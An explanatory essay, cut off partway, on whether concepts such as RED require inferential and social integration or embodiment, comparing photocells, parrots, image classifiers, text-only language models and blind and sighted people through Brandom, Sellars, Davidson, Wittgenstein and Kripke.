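# Whether concepts require integration and embodiment, and whether isolated category representations count as concepts

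## What a concept is, and the two questions about it

Concepts are the parts of thoughts. Someone who thinks that a tomato is red uses a concept of tomatoes and a concept of redness, and can use either again in other thoughts. Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals, so RED is the concept, "red" is the English word and red is the colour. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence 2023), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats it as fairly uncontroversial that people rely on concepts when they categorise, infer, remember, learn and decide. Researchers still disagree about what sort of thing a concept is and what it takes to have one.

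Two disputes about what it takes to have a concept often overlap. The first is about integration. Many things contain a category representation of red, meaning an internal state that reliably responds to red things, whatever else it does. Some theorists think such a state can be a concept by itself, and others think it must connect with other representations or with a shared practice. The second dispute, about embodiment, is over whether only something with a body that senses and acts can have concepts.

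### Six systems that respond to red

A photocell passes more current when more light falls on it. With a red filter in front, it responds to red things, but also to white ones, because white light contains red. A factory separating red balls from white and green ones therefore adds a second photocell behind a green filter and a circuit that compares the two. The device then sorts well as long as the lighting stays the same, but it uses its detection of red only for sorting.

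The philosopher Robert Brandom (2008), in *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, imagines a parrot that squawks "That's red" whenever a red thing is in view, but does not know that a red thing is coloured or that it cannot be wholly green. Some real parrots can do much more. Pepperberg (2020), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, describes her Grey parrot Alex, who could name the colour, shape or material of the same object, depending on which she asked for, even when the object was new to him. When shown two objects, he could also answer "What color bigger?", and he said "none" when they were the same size. Many other parrots only mimic. The survey *Name use by companion parrots* found that many pet birds say a name only as part of a greeting, though 67% of the 45 Grey parrots with usable descriptions used names appropriately. An argument about Brandom's parrot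 may therefore not apply to Alex.

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. If "red" is on the list, the classifier can apply that label to photographs it has never processed. It cannot output a label that is not on the list or answer a question about the photograph.

A text-only model (a language model trained only on text) has close to the opposite profile. It will write that scarlet is a kind of red and that ripe tomatoes are red, but it has no way to perceive a tomato or a picture of one. (Many current chatbots are multimodal, meaning they also train on images.) In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) used the internal activity of text-only models to reach 96.7% accuracy on a colour classification task, but found only a weak match between the arrangement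 of colours inside the models and that in human colour perception.

People blind from birth also know red mostly from what others say about it. According to the *Consensus Paper*, a joint survey of research on abstract concepts, many know that red is closer to orange than to green and that people arrange colours in a circle, and they can reason about colours as causes and effects. But they cannot match a shirt to trousers by colour. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites an earlier experiment in which most blind participants accurately named the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort the same items into groups.

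A sighted adult does all of these things, and they are roughly the jobs that theorists expect a concept to do. She sorts red things from others. She draws inferences, for instance that a tomato is ripe because it is red. She combines RED with other concepts into new thoughts, such as that no red umbrella has ever been to the Moon. She also shares the concept with other people. She and a friend can disagree over whether a curtain is red or orange only if they mean the same thing by "red". The photocell does only the sorting. Much of the argument about the other systems concerns which of these jobs a concept must do and which it merely tends to do in people.

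### Three things that "concept" has meant

The logician Gottlob Frege complained in 1892 that people used the word "concept" sometimes in a psychological sense, sometimes in a logical sense, and sometimes in a confused mixture of both. *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2007) opens with his remark, and usage has not changed much.

Most cognitive scientists use "concept" to mean a mental representation, a particular item in the mind or brain that stands for something and occurs in thoughts roughly as a word occurs in sentences. Defenders of this view argue that a finite stock of reusable parts would explain how people can think an unbounded number of thoughts. It would also explain how one thought can lead to another both rationally and causally, since the parts are physical and carry meaning. Daniel Dennett objected that most people believe that zebras in the wild don't wear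 overcoats, although they have never thought about it, so it is hard to see which mental representation the belief could consist in.

Other philosophers, including Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, identify concepts with abilities. On this view, having RED means being able to do things such as tell red things from others and draw some conclusions about them. Dummett argues that explaining concepts by inner items leads to a regress. Suppose that an image or an inner word comes to mind whenever someone thinks of red. We would still need to explain what makes that item stand for red, and a further inner item would raise the same question. He thought it better to stop at the public use of words and explain that directly. Margolis and Laurence report the usual reply that a list of abilities explains little about the mental processes behind them and does not explain how people can keep having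 new thoughts without limit.

In a third usage, a concept is an abstract object, most often what Frege called a sense, which is a way of presenting something in thought. "Red" and "the colour of ripe tomatoes" may pick out the same colour, but a person can learn something from hearing that red is the colour of ripe tomatoes, so the two expressions differ in sense. Christopher Peacocke, who holds this view, argues that two people can mentally represent the same concept differently, and that there may be concepts no human will ever acquire. Defenders of mental representations answer that representations come in types, as words do, and that a type can exist even if no one has produced an instance of it. They also object that senses stand outside the world of causes, and that "grasping" a sense is a metaphor that still needs to be explained.

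The question of whether a machine or a bird has the concept RED means different things on different views of concepts. If concepts are representations, the question is whether the system has an inner state of the right kind. If they are abilities, it is whether the system can do enough of the right things. If they are senses, it is whether the system stands in the right relation to something that exists apart from it. Margolis and Laurence disagree with those who consider the dispute merely verbal, because each usage comes with its own commitments about how to study the mind.

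### Having a concept and coming to have it

Concept possession is having a concept, and concept formation is the process of coming to have it. One child may learn RED from picture books and another from traffic lights, and both may end up with the same concept. Brandom assigns the two topics to different disciplines. Psychologists and AI researchers ask how a creature or machine manages to possess a concept, while philosophers ask what counts as possessing one. On his view, a learned response to red is no closer to being a description of things as red than an innate one.

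The distinction is easy to lose with neural networks, because engineers know in detail how they trained a network and much less about what resulted. Training is how a network would form concepts, but whether it possesses any is a question about the trained network. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against what they call the redescription fallacy, the inference that a model can only predict words because engineers trained it to predict words. They add that the training data and task plausibly limit what a model can learn. The training history is therefore evidence about which concepts a network possesses, but settling the question also requires examining the trained network.

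A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. To train an image classifier, engineers feed it a picture as a grid of numbers, and the last layer produces a score for every possible label. In the usual design these scores are probabilities that add up to one, so a higher score for "red" leaves less for "green". A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and an optimisation procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. After millions of repetitions, the network also scores pictures outside the training set accurately.

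A language model learns through the same kind of adjustment, but on a different task. It receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that might come next. After "She stopped because the traffic light was", for example, training raises the probability of "red". This stage, called pretraining, can use trillions of words of human writing. In posttraining, engineers then train the model on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing the text.

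Researchers need to examine a network's internal activity to find out whether it represents red and what it does with the representation. At each layer, this activity is a list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point *h* in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a direction *v* in that space that corresponds to one thing or property. If the network has a feature for red, *h* lies further along *v* when the input is an image of a fire engine, or the words "fire engine", than when it is an image of a lawn.

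A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to read specific information from another model's internal activity. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) uses descriptions from a game in which a speaker describes one of three colour chips and a listener guesses which one. The probe takes a language model's internal activity for a description and outputs three coordinates for the chip in a colour space where distance approximates how different two colours look to people. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) used a similar method with vision in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*. They trained new output layers on an object-recognition network to classify colours, to find out whether the network already divided colours into categories.

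A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. A tree's rings, for example, carry information about the tree's age that the tree does not use. Researchers test for use by intervening. In steering, they change a feature's activity by hand, for example by replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the push, and observe what the network does. If a push along the supposed red feature makes a language model call a banana red, but the model still writes that the banana is the colour of a lemon, the feature affects the naming and little else. Researchers can also remove information to see what changes. Millière and Buckner cite work in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activity impaired its subject-verb agreement, which is good evidence that the model had been using that information.

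### Kinds of integration and senses of embodiment

"Integration" can refer to at least three kinds of connection. Inferential integration links RED to reasons and consequences, so that a thinker can infer that something scarlet is red, that something red is coloured, and that something red all over is not green. Combinatorial integration is the ability to combine RED with other concepts in new thoughts. Gareth Evans's generality constraint is a strict version of this, requiring that anyone who can think that the tomato is red and the lime is round can also think that the tomato is round and the lime is red. Social integration makes the use of "red" part of a shared practice in which people correct mistakes, compare paint samples and stop at red lights.

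These can occur separately. A program with a handful of stored rules about colour words has some inferential links but takes part in no practice. A toddler who says "red" of an orange ball and accepts correction takes part in the practice before she can draw many of the inferences. When Alex answered "What color bigger?", he brought colour and relative size together, which looks like combination over at least a small range, whatever else he could infer about colours.

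"Embodiment" is used even more loosely. The weakest sense requires only that red things causally affect the system, as they do the photocell. A more demanding sense requires that thinking about red use the same format of representation as seeing it. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* discusses an experiment in which sighted and blind people judged the similarity of colour words in a brain scanner. The similarity of the colours was reflected in visual cortex in the sighted and in language-related regions in the blind, so the format differed though the task was the same. A third sense requires a body that can act, for example by reaching for a red berry and turning it over. The last sense requires a body with needs, for which it matters whether the berry is ripe.

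Theories of embodied cognition usually claim that knowledge consists at least partly in re-running the sensory and motor states of earlier experience. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* points out that this re-running might be necessary for the knowledge, might contribute to it without being necessary, or might merely accompany it. Evidence that visual areas become active when people read colour words is compatible with all three possibilities.

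Laid side by side, the six systems show how far the two questions are from being one question.

| System | What its response to red connects with | Embodiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photocell | a switch | causal contact |
| Brandom's parrot | one spoken phrase | contact, sensory format, a body that acts and has needs |
| Image classifier | scores for the other labels | contact by way of pictures; arguably a sensory format |
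| Text-only model | inferences and combinations in what it writes; social integration disputed | none of its own; indirect contact through human writers |
| Person blind from birth | inferences, combinations, a shared practice | a body that acts and has needs, but no visual contact with red |
| Sighted adult | inferences, combinations, a shared practice | all four senses |

The parrot has a body in every sense considered here, but its response to red leads to nothing beyond the squawk. It is a case of fragmentation, because the parrot recognises red without drawing the inferences that go with recognition in people. The text-only model has no body, yet what it writes about red fits with what it writes about blood, tomatoes and traffic. Whether its internal states are connected in the way its sentences are is a separate question, to be investigated with probes and steering. A person could therefore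 hold that concepts need integration alone, a body alone, both, or neither. Some philosophers do tie the two together, for instance by arguing that only creatures with needs can take part in the practices that give "red" its use. They need an argument for this link because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

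## The view that concepts need reasons and inferences

The photocell, the parrot and a person who reports that a tomato is red all respond reliably to red things, and they might be equally accurate. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, calls this shared ability a reliable differential responsive disposition and notes that it is common. Iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so in the same sense it sorts its surroundings into two kinds, and it would have concepts if sorting were enough for having them.

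The person differs because she can use her response in reasoning. She can infer "red" from "scarlet" and "coloured" from "red", and she can rule out "green all over" when something is red. These links make up the inferential role of "red". For Brandom (2018), understanding a claim likewise means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it.

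The parrot's squawk has no such links. We can still learn from it that something red is nearby, but only by relying on a correlation, as we do with a photocell. A person who says the tomato is red gives testimony, and we can use what she said as a premise in our own reasoning or ask her how she knows. Inferentialism is the view that concepts depend on such links, and that a category representation becomes a concept through inferential integration.

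### Labelling and describing

Brandom imagines a wand that lights up when pointed at anything "grivey". Its owner finds that doorknobs and cats are grivey and that window shades and dogs are not. She could apply the word without error and still not know what she had learned about a cat by calling it grivey. In a second example, someone clearing an attic finds red, yellow and green stickers on the boxes. At first she can tell only that boxes with the same colour have something in common. She then learns that the boxes' owner put red stickers on the ones to throw away. A red sticker now describes a box, because she can infer from it that the box should be thrown away.

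Brandom therefore defines description as "classification with consequences". He takes the idea from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars and adds Dummett's point that a word's meaning has two aspects: the circumstances in which it is right to apply the word and the consequences of applying it. Two sentences can share the first and differ in the second. A person may be entitled to say "I will write a book about Hegel" in exactly the same circumstances as "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel", but only the first implies that lightning will not strike her dead before she starts. The sentences therefore differ in content, and studying when people utter them would not reveal the difference.

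The inferences a concept requires don't have to involve formal logic. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom uses Sellars's term "material inference" for a step that is good because of what its concepts mean, such as the step from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" to "Princeton is east of Pittsburgh". The step from "scarlet" to "red" is of this kind. Brandom rejects the idea that the reasoner must be silently adding a premise such as "If something is scarlet, it is red". He argues that this credits her with a hidden grasp of logic when she has shown only that she can tell good steps from bad ones, and that the extra ability explains nothing more. So a thinker could have the concept RED before she had any word for "if".

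By this standard, an image classifier that outputs "red" and does nothing further with the result is only labelling. Brandom calls a finer label, such as "red and round but not shiny", a "compound label" because it adds detail to the conditions for applying the label but adds no consequences of applying it.

However, he does not think the word "concept" is worth arguing over. People may call labels concepts, as long as they do not also credit the labeller with the reasoning that belongs to descriptions. This important concession allows an isolated category representation to be a concept in an undemanding sense. The disagreement is then about what one may infer about a parrot or a network from the fact that it has such a representation.

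### Why even colours need other concepts

Colour seems to be the hardest case for inferentialism, since people apply "red" just by looking. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars responds with a story about John, who works in a necktie shop. John has learned the colour words in the usual way, but has only ever looked at things in good light. After installing electric lighting, he shows a customer a tie that he takes to be green. The customer takes him outside, where he sees that it is blue. John suggests that electric light changes the tie's colour and daylight changes it back, but the customer replies that this would be a strange kind of change. Eventually John learns to say, inside the shop, that the tie *looks* green.

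Sellars argues that when John says the tie "looks green", he expresses the same inclination to call it green as when he says it "is green", but holds back from endorsing the claim. He is not reporting a simpler and safer fact from which he builds up his idea of green things. Someone must therefore already have the concept of being green to understand how something could merely look green. Having that concept involves knowing how to check a colour, for instance by carrying the tie to the door. John must know that good light is the right condition for judging colour, as well as say "green" at the right times in that light. He can have GREEN only by having "a whole battery of concepts of which it is one element".

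The same goes for RED. A white ball under a red lamp sends red light to the eye, and a person who knows about the lamp can discount it. Engineers could build a sorting device that measured the lamp's light and corrected for it, but Sellars also requires the subject to know why the correction is needed. This requirement is demanding, since a small child who names the colours of her toys correctly but has never thought about lighting would not yet have RED. It may also be circular, because one has to notice the colours of things to find out which conditions are right for judging them. Sellars answers that people first acquire habits of response one at a time, and later acquire the concepts as a group. Whether children actually learn this way is a question about concept formation.

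### RED after "if" and "not"

Labels and descriptions are the lowest two of the four levels Brandom distinguishes. To reach the third, a system must separate the content of a claim from the act of making it. If John says "The traffic light is red", a listener may infer from the content that the cars facing it ought to stop. She may also infer, from the fact that John made the claim, that he can see the light and believes it is red.

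Someone who says "If the traffic light is red, the cars ought to stop" has not called the light red, so "red" must contribute something to the sentence that does not depend on anyone's applying it. A careful speaker would assert "The light is red" and "I believe that the light is red" on the same occasions, but the two contribute differently to conditionals. "If the light is red, the light is red" is a safe inference, but "If I believe that the light is red, the light is red" is not, because the speaker may be wrong. Brandom uses Dummett's term "ingredient content" for what a claim contributes to longer sentences like these.

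"Not" works similarly. A parrot that declines to squawk at a lime is withholding a label, which is different from having the content NOT RED. A thinker can reuse that content, as in "If the tomato is not red, leave it on the plant." Brandom also suggests a behavioural test for understanding "if", in which a creature is told that if the red light is on, there is a biscuit in the drawer. A creature that understands will not object when the light is off, or ignore the light and run to the drawer anyway. With "if", a thinker can also state links that she previously only followed in practice, such as that if something is scarlet, it is red. Brandom leaves open whether chimpanzees or African grey parrots can do any of this, and asks whether anyone has ever tried to teach conditionals to primates.

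The fourth level requires finding patterns in sentences that are not parts of the sentences. Take "Ann painted Ann red", "Bob painted Bob red" and "Ann painted Bob red". The first two share a pattern that the third lacks, "*x* painted *x* red", in which the same name fills both gaps. No word in the sentences accounts for this similarity. Frege called attention to such patterns, which Brandom, following Dummett, calls complex predicates. They matter because inferences depend on them. If P(*x*, *y*) means that *x* painted *y* red, then ∃*x* P(*x*, *x*), "someone painted themselves red", implies ∃*x*∃*y* P(*x*, *y*), "someone painted someone red", but the second does not imply the first.

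Complex predicates also yield concepts that cannot be formed by overlapping classes, as RED AND ROUND can. One example is the concept of a paint chart on which every red has a darker red beside it. Overlapping the class of charts with the class of red things does not pick out those charts, because the concept depends on how each red on a chart relates to another. A system at this level must be able to take a sentence apart, hold some pieces fixed, vary the others and keep track of which gaps must be filled by the same thing.

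Brandom thinks that nothing could count as using concepts at a higher level without also using them at the lower ones. He stresses that this ordering is not a claim about psychology. The step from the first level to the second matters most for the question of who has RED. The upper two levels concern how much a thinker can do with RED once she has it.

### Davidson on being wrong

Donald Davidson arrives at a similar restriction by asking what it takes to make a mistake. Suppose a sorting machine puts a white ball lit by a red lamp into the bin for red balls. Its builder will call that a mistake, because she wanted red balls. But the machine's behaviour fits the rule "balls that send red light to the sensor", and by that rule it has made no mistake.

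Davidson argues in *Externalisms* that an account of concepts must explain error, or it will not distinguish having a concept from merely having a disposition. A creature could be disposed to respond only to cows, or to both cows and fake cows, and neither disposition involves any thought. But to mistake a fake cow for a cow, the creature needs the concept COW, which the fake cow does not fall under. It does not help if many creatures share the disposition. The sunflowers in a field all turn towards the sun, but they are not following a rule, so one that turned the wrong way would not be breaking a rule.

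Davidson's own proposal is a triangle of two creatures and a shared object, such as a cow. Each creature responds to cows and observes how the other responds to them. Because each comes to connect the other's reactions with cows, the creatures themselves, and not only a biologist watching them, can notice when their reactions differ. Davidson's example is two lionesses cornering a gazelle, each watching both the gazelle and the other lioness.

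The triangle also helps to determine what a response is about. When someone sees a tomato and says "red", the causes of her response include the tomato, the light and the activity of her nerves, and any of these might seem to be what she means. Two people looking at the tomato share just one of these causes, the tomato itself, where their lines of sight meet. Davidson claims only that this arrangement is necessary for concepts. He admits that it does not show which of two creatures is right when they disagree.

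An image classifier does not meet this standard. The loss that measures its errors is part of the training procedure, and the trained classifier can run without it, so only the engineers recognize its mistakes as mistakes.

Davidson also argued, more controversially, that any belief at all requires language. The blog Notes from the Wired recounts his example of a coin. Finding my pocket empty surprises me if I believed there was a coin in it, but not if I had no belief about it. Davidson thinks surprise involves being aware that what I believed differs from what is the case, so it requires the concept of a belief. He holds that only creatures with language can have that concept. If he is right, dogs and infants have no beliefs, and so no concepts of the kind that figure in beliefs.

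*Davidson on Believers* rejects the argument, drawing on developmental and comparative psychology. The argument's premises are all true only if "concept of belief" changes meaning partway through, and then the conclusion does not follow. The coin example shows how this could happen. To be surprised by an empty food bowl, an animal may need only to register a mismatch between what it expected and what it found, which does not seem to require language. Thinking of beliefs *as* beliefs, which may be false, might well require language, but it is doubtful that surprise requires such thinking. The triangle argument does not rely on this premise and may survive the objection, but it supports a weaker conclusion, which links concepts to interaction with other creatures rather than to speech.

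### If every link matters

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different objection, to inferentialism in general. A shopper may conclude that a tomato is ripe because it is red. A gardener who grows striped and yellow varieties is more careful about judging ripeness by color, and a physicist draws conclusions about wavelengths that neither of the others would. If all the inferences a person draws with "red" fix her concept, the three have different concepts. They could not disagree about whether a curtain is red, because they would mean different things by "red", and each would lose her old concept whenever she learned something new about red things. This is the problem with conceptual holism, the view that a concept's content depends on its links with many or all of the thinker's other concepts.

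One response is that the shopper's concept only has to be similar to the gardener's, not the same. Fodor and Lepore answer that similarity here means sharing many inferences, and two people share an inference only if the concepts in it are the same. Calling the two concepts similar therefore already assumes that the shopper and the gardener have some of the same concepts.

A more common reply is that only some inferences are constitutive, meaning that they help to make the concept what it is. Brandom himself requires mastery of "at least some" of a concept's links. The inference from "red" to "coloured" would then belong to RED, while the one from "red" to "ripe" would be knowledge about tomatoes. This line is hard to draw in general. W. V. Quine had argued that no principled boundary separates truths of meaning from very well-established facts, which is a problem for the obvious test of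 whether an inference is good purely because of what the words mean. "Nothing is red and green all over", for example, could be a truth about the meaning of colour words or a fact about how eyes work. Brandom's examples make the line even harder to draw, because he counts the step from seeing lightning to expecting thunder among the inferences that give concepts their content, although people learned that link by observing the weather. If that step helps to fix LIGHTNING, it is hard to see why the step from "red" to "ripe" should contribute nothing to RED.

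Brandom's work suggests a better answer, that people share a concept when they are answerable to the same standards, even if they draw different inferences. Brandom compares making a claim with signing a mortgage. A twenty-two-year-old may understand the terms less well than some seventeen-year-olds do, but her signature binds her and theirs would not, because the community treats her as able to commit herself. Similarly, the shopper and the physicist can be bound by the same standards for "red" although one of them knows far more about what follows from it. This explains how they can disagree. It does not say which inferences the common standards include, so Quine's problem now applies to the community's standards. Brandom's account also makes having a concept depend partly on how others treat a speaker, which we could not discover by examining only her own mental links.

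### Inference without contact

We can imagine a program that makes every correct inference about red, such as from "scarlet" to "red" and from "red" to "coloured", and that also handles "if" and "not" correctly. But it has no sensor and cannot move anything. We can fairly ask what makes its symbol stand for the colour red rather than for something else with the same pattern of inferential links.

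Inferentialists largely accept the point, so they require more than inferences. Sellars called the step from seeing a tomato to saying "It's red" a language-entry move, and the step from "It's red" to "It's coloured" a language-language move. Exit moves go from language to action. In Brandom's example, someone classifies what is in her hand as a raspberry and as red, concludes that it is ripe, and eats it. Brandom says that entry moves without inferences would be "blind" and inferences without entry moves would be "empty", though strictly neither would count as a move in a language at all.

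The requirement applies to the whole network of concepts, not to each concept in it. People apply GENE and QUARK only by inference. This can change for a given concept, as it did with Pluto, which astronomers first inferred from another planet's orbit and later saw through telescopes. On this view, a person blind from birth can have RED, much as a layperson has QUARK, because many of her other concepts have entries and exits.

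Inferentialism thus takes a modest position on embodiment. Things must be able to affect what a thinker says, and what it says must be able to affect what it does. But Brandom reports that for Sellars's purposes it makes no essential difference whether an artefact or a creature that feels does the responding. A camera and a motor could therefore provide the entries and exits, as long as the thinker also made the inferences.

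### Language models as reasoners

A text-only model is close to the imaginary program, and researchers disagree about whether it has even the inferences. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns how pieces of text relate to each other, from referential semantics, which concerns how they relate to things. He thinks it odd to deny that models have inferential semantics, since they match or exceed people on tests of whether one sentence follows from another and whether one term falls under another, as "car" falls under "vehicle". They can't be reciting, because they are too small to memorise most of their training text and they cope with text they have never processed. Søgaard argues that a system needs something that represents cars as vehicles to infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle. He calls a network of such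 relations a world model if it is broad enough, so a few hard-wired links from "scarlet" to "red" to "coloured" would not qualify.

Others, including John Searle and, more recently, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, have argued that training on sequences of words can produce only syntax. Søgaard suspects that many of them really mean that models lack reference. He ascribes this position to Baggio and Murphy (2024), who grant that models have inferential semantics but argue against the usual explanations of how a model's words could refer to things.

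Søgaard holds that models have both kinds. His main evidence is that researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary by aligning the internal word representations of models for two languages, without using any translated examples. Researchers have also found simple mappings between the representations of text models and image models. He considers colour a natural case in which the arrangement of representations could fix what words refer to, whereas names depend more on chains of communication between speakers. The evidence for RED is more limited than this suggests, because Loyola and colleagues found only a weak match between the arrangement of colours in text-only models and in human perception.

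Even a complete world model might not satisfy Brandom, who asks whether a system commits itself to anything. Sellars described a sceptical view on which some apparent reasoning is only "activated associations which mimic inference", and a critic could say this of a model that writes "red" after "scarlet" because the words often occur together. But the habit's origin doesn't settle whether the model is inferring, since on Brandom's account children also start by learning to respond to sentences with other sentences. A fairer test would be whether a model that has called a curtain red refuses to call it green, gives reasons when asked, and withdraws the claim when those reasons fail.

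Another question is who decides whether a system has passed. Søgaard criticises the proposal that only chatbots, which learn from human feedback, can refer to things. If this extra training happened to leave a model's weights unchanged, the proposal would imply that the chatbot understands language but the identical original does not, which he finds absurd. An inferentialist like Brandom could accept a similar result about commitments. Two identical signatures can differ in whether they bind the signer, and if applying RED is a status of that sort, two identical networks could differ in whether they have it. But then researchers could not tell from a network's internal activity alone whether it has the concept. They would also have to study how people use the network and hold it to what it writes.

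## The view that concepts need a shared language and way of living

Brandom's commitments exist only where people hold one another to what they say. Ludwig Wittgenstein had already tied language to shared activities in the *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953. In its first numbered remark, someone brings a shopkeeper a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", finds "red" next to a colour sample on a chart, and counts to five, taking out a matching apple at each number. Wittgenstein asks what "five" means and how the shopkeeper knows what to do with the chart. He answers that the shopkeeper simply acts as described, and that explanations come to an end somewhere.

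The shopkeeper does something different with each word, so it would be misleading to say that all three words get their meaning by naming things. Wittgenstein later proposes that, in a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language. He also imagines a builder who calls out "slab" or "beam" and an assistant who brings the right stone. A teacher could train the assistant by pointing at a slab and saying the word, but with different training, the same pointing might have taught him to take slabs away. Wittgenstein compares this to a brake lever, which is a brake lever only because of the mechanism around it. Similarly, a teacher who points at a tomato and says "red" to a child could be naming its colour, shape or ripeness, depending on what she and the child do before and afterwards.

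Wittgenstein uses the term "form of life" for the shared activities, reactions and needs within which words have their use. Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, points out that the term occurs only three times in the *Investigations* and was already an ordinary German expression. He also doubts that the four words used by Wittgenstein's builders could be anyone's whole language, but thinks this doesn't undermine the main point that speaking is part of a way of living.

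### How a use of "red" can be wrong

Having a concept requires a difference between applying it correctly and incorrectly. Wittgenstein looks for the source of this difference in his remarks on rule-following. He imagines a pupil who has learned to add two and writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, 1008. When the teacher objects, the pupil replies that he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit the rule "add two up to 1000 and four after that" as well as they fit the teacher's rule.

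The same problem arises for RED. Suppose Mia has called tomatoes, bricks and fire engines red, but has never come across a pomegranate. Her past use fits the rule we follow and a rule that excludes pomegranates equally well. What, then, makes "red" the right word for her to use when she first sees one? A definition in her head would not settle this, because it would consist of more words that she would also have to apply correctly. A mental picture of red would not settle how to compare things with it, since a sample can stand for one exact shade or for any red.

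Perhaps Mia means red because she is disposed to call the pomegranate red. Saul Kripke attacked this answer at length in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His objection resembles Davidson's point about the sorting machine: a disposition tells us what Mia will say, for instance under a red lamp, but not what she ought to say. Someone could reply that only her dispositions in good conditions count, but they must then say which conditions are good without relying on the idea of applying the word correctly. (Other philosophers hope to get the standard from the biological or trained function of her response.)

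Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in a diary on each day that he has a certain sensation. The man cannot define the sign, and no one else could find out what it stands for, so there is no outside standard for its use. Wittgenstein objects that the man has no criterion of correctness. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so it makes no sense to call his use of the sign "right". Checking one memory of the sensation against another would be like buying a second copy of the morning paper to confirm what the first one said.

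A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that public checks have the same weakness. Mia can compare the pomegranate with a paint chart, but she still has to recognise the sample, and if recognition always needed a further check, no check would ever be complete. Ayer seems right about this, and his point rules out any version of the argument that demands proof for every use of a word. But Mia is still better off than the diarist, because she can find out from the chart or another person that she was wrong, and he has no way to find out that he was.

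A shared practice can therefore supply what her dispositions could not. Other people call the pomegranate red, ask Mia to look again in daylight, or explain that they don't count maroon as red. Hacker explains that people must agree on how to use a standard and also mostly agree in their results. Measuring would cease to exist if people with rulers never got the same length, and so would colour matching if people with the same paint charts never agreed on a match.

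Wittgenstein denies that agreement decides what is true. The agreement he has in mind is "not in opinions, but rather in form of life". A whole town could mistake a white wall at sunset for a pink one, and everyone in it would be wrong by a standard they share. Sharing a practice also takes more than behaving alike, as Davidson's sunflowers do, because people treat some departures from the practice as mistakes.

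### Whether one person could have the practice

Kripke took Wittgenstein to conclude that no fact about Mia by herself makes it true that she means red. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, we can observe whether her use agrees with ours in enough cases, and if it does, we may say that she means what we mean. On this reading, only a member of a speech-community can mean anything. Kripke was setting out Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* record, and did not put it forward as his own view.

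Gordon Baker and Hacker rejected the social reading in 1984. They argued that following a rule takes a regular practice, which one person could have. A castaway could paint colour samples on a cave wall, sort berries by them, and move a berry when he noticed it was in the wrong heap. Norman Malcolm defended the social reading against them, and Wittgenstein's text gives some support to both sides. Wittgenstein says that there could not have been only one occasion on which someone followed a rule, but this doesn't rule out there being only one person who follows rules. He also imagines people who speak only to themselves, in a language an explorer might manage to translate. Yet he calls following a rule a custom and an institution. Kripke held that we can describe a castaway as following rules, but that in doing so we take him into our community and judge him by our criteria.

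The argument is much stronger against the diarist, whose sign nobody else could learn, than against the castaway. If the castaway has the concept RED, then a concept requires a standard and a way to correct oneself by it, and social integration is just how people usually get them.

### Whose standard a classifier answers to

Suppose someone labeling training pictures for an image classifier clicks "red" for a photograph of a lime. Training then penalizes the classifier for answering "green" for that picture. Engineers who noticed this would correct the label rather than conclude that limes are red. So even the engineers judge the labels by how English speakers use "red". The classifier's outputs are right or wrong by the same standard, because people use them as applications of the English word.

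The classifier does nothing with the standard, so in the story of the apples it is closer to the shopkeeper's chart than to the shopkeeper. Like the brake lever's function, the function of its output depends on the surrounding system. Engineers could install the same network in a fruit-packing machine and use its "red" output to open the gate for ripe tomatoes. The output would then serve as a label for ripeness, although nothing inside the network had changed.

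Being trained by other people doesn't count against the classifier. Wittgenstein says that adults teach a child her first words by training rather than explanation, and her parents set the standard for her much as the labellers do for the network. But the child later uses the standard herself, as when she tells her brother that his crayon is orange and holds it up against the box to prove it.

Even philosophers close to Wittgenstein can disagree about how much of this a creature must do. In *Wittgenstein on Concepts*, Glock (2024) agrees with Wittgenstein that having a concept is a special kind of ability, but denies that concepts are abilities, techniques or rules. He proposes to tell concepts apart by combining Frege's test of whether two expressions are cognitively equivalent with Wittgenstein's idea that explanations of a word determine its meaning.

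If possessing a concept is an ability, animals could have concepts too. In *Animals, Thoughts and Concepts* (2000), Glock argued that Davidson's arguments do not rule out simple thoughts in creatures without language, though the words we use to describe those thoughts imply connections that the animal's thoughts lack. Wittgenstein writes that a dog believes his master is at the door, and asks whether the dog can also believe that his master will come the day after tomorrow.

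Being able to sort things is not enough to have a concept, because the photocell can do that. Plausibly, the animal must also be able to treat its own sorting as mistaken. A monkey that put a red berry among the green ones, looked again and moved it would give some evidence of this ability, as would a parrot that changed its answer after a second look. Brandom's parrot, as he describes it, does not correct itself in this way.

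### Borrowing a concept from other people

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and thought of both only as large deciduous trees. But when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because other people in his community could tell the two apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

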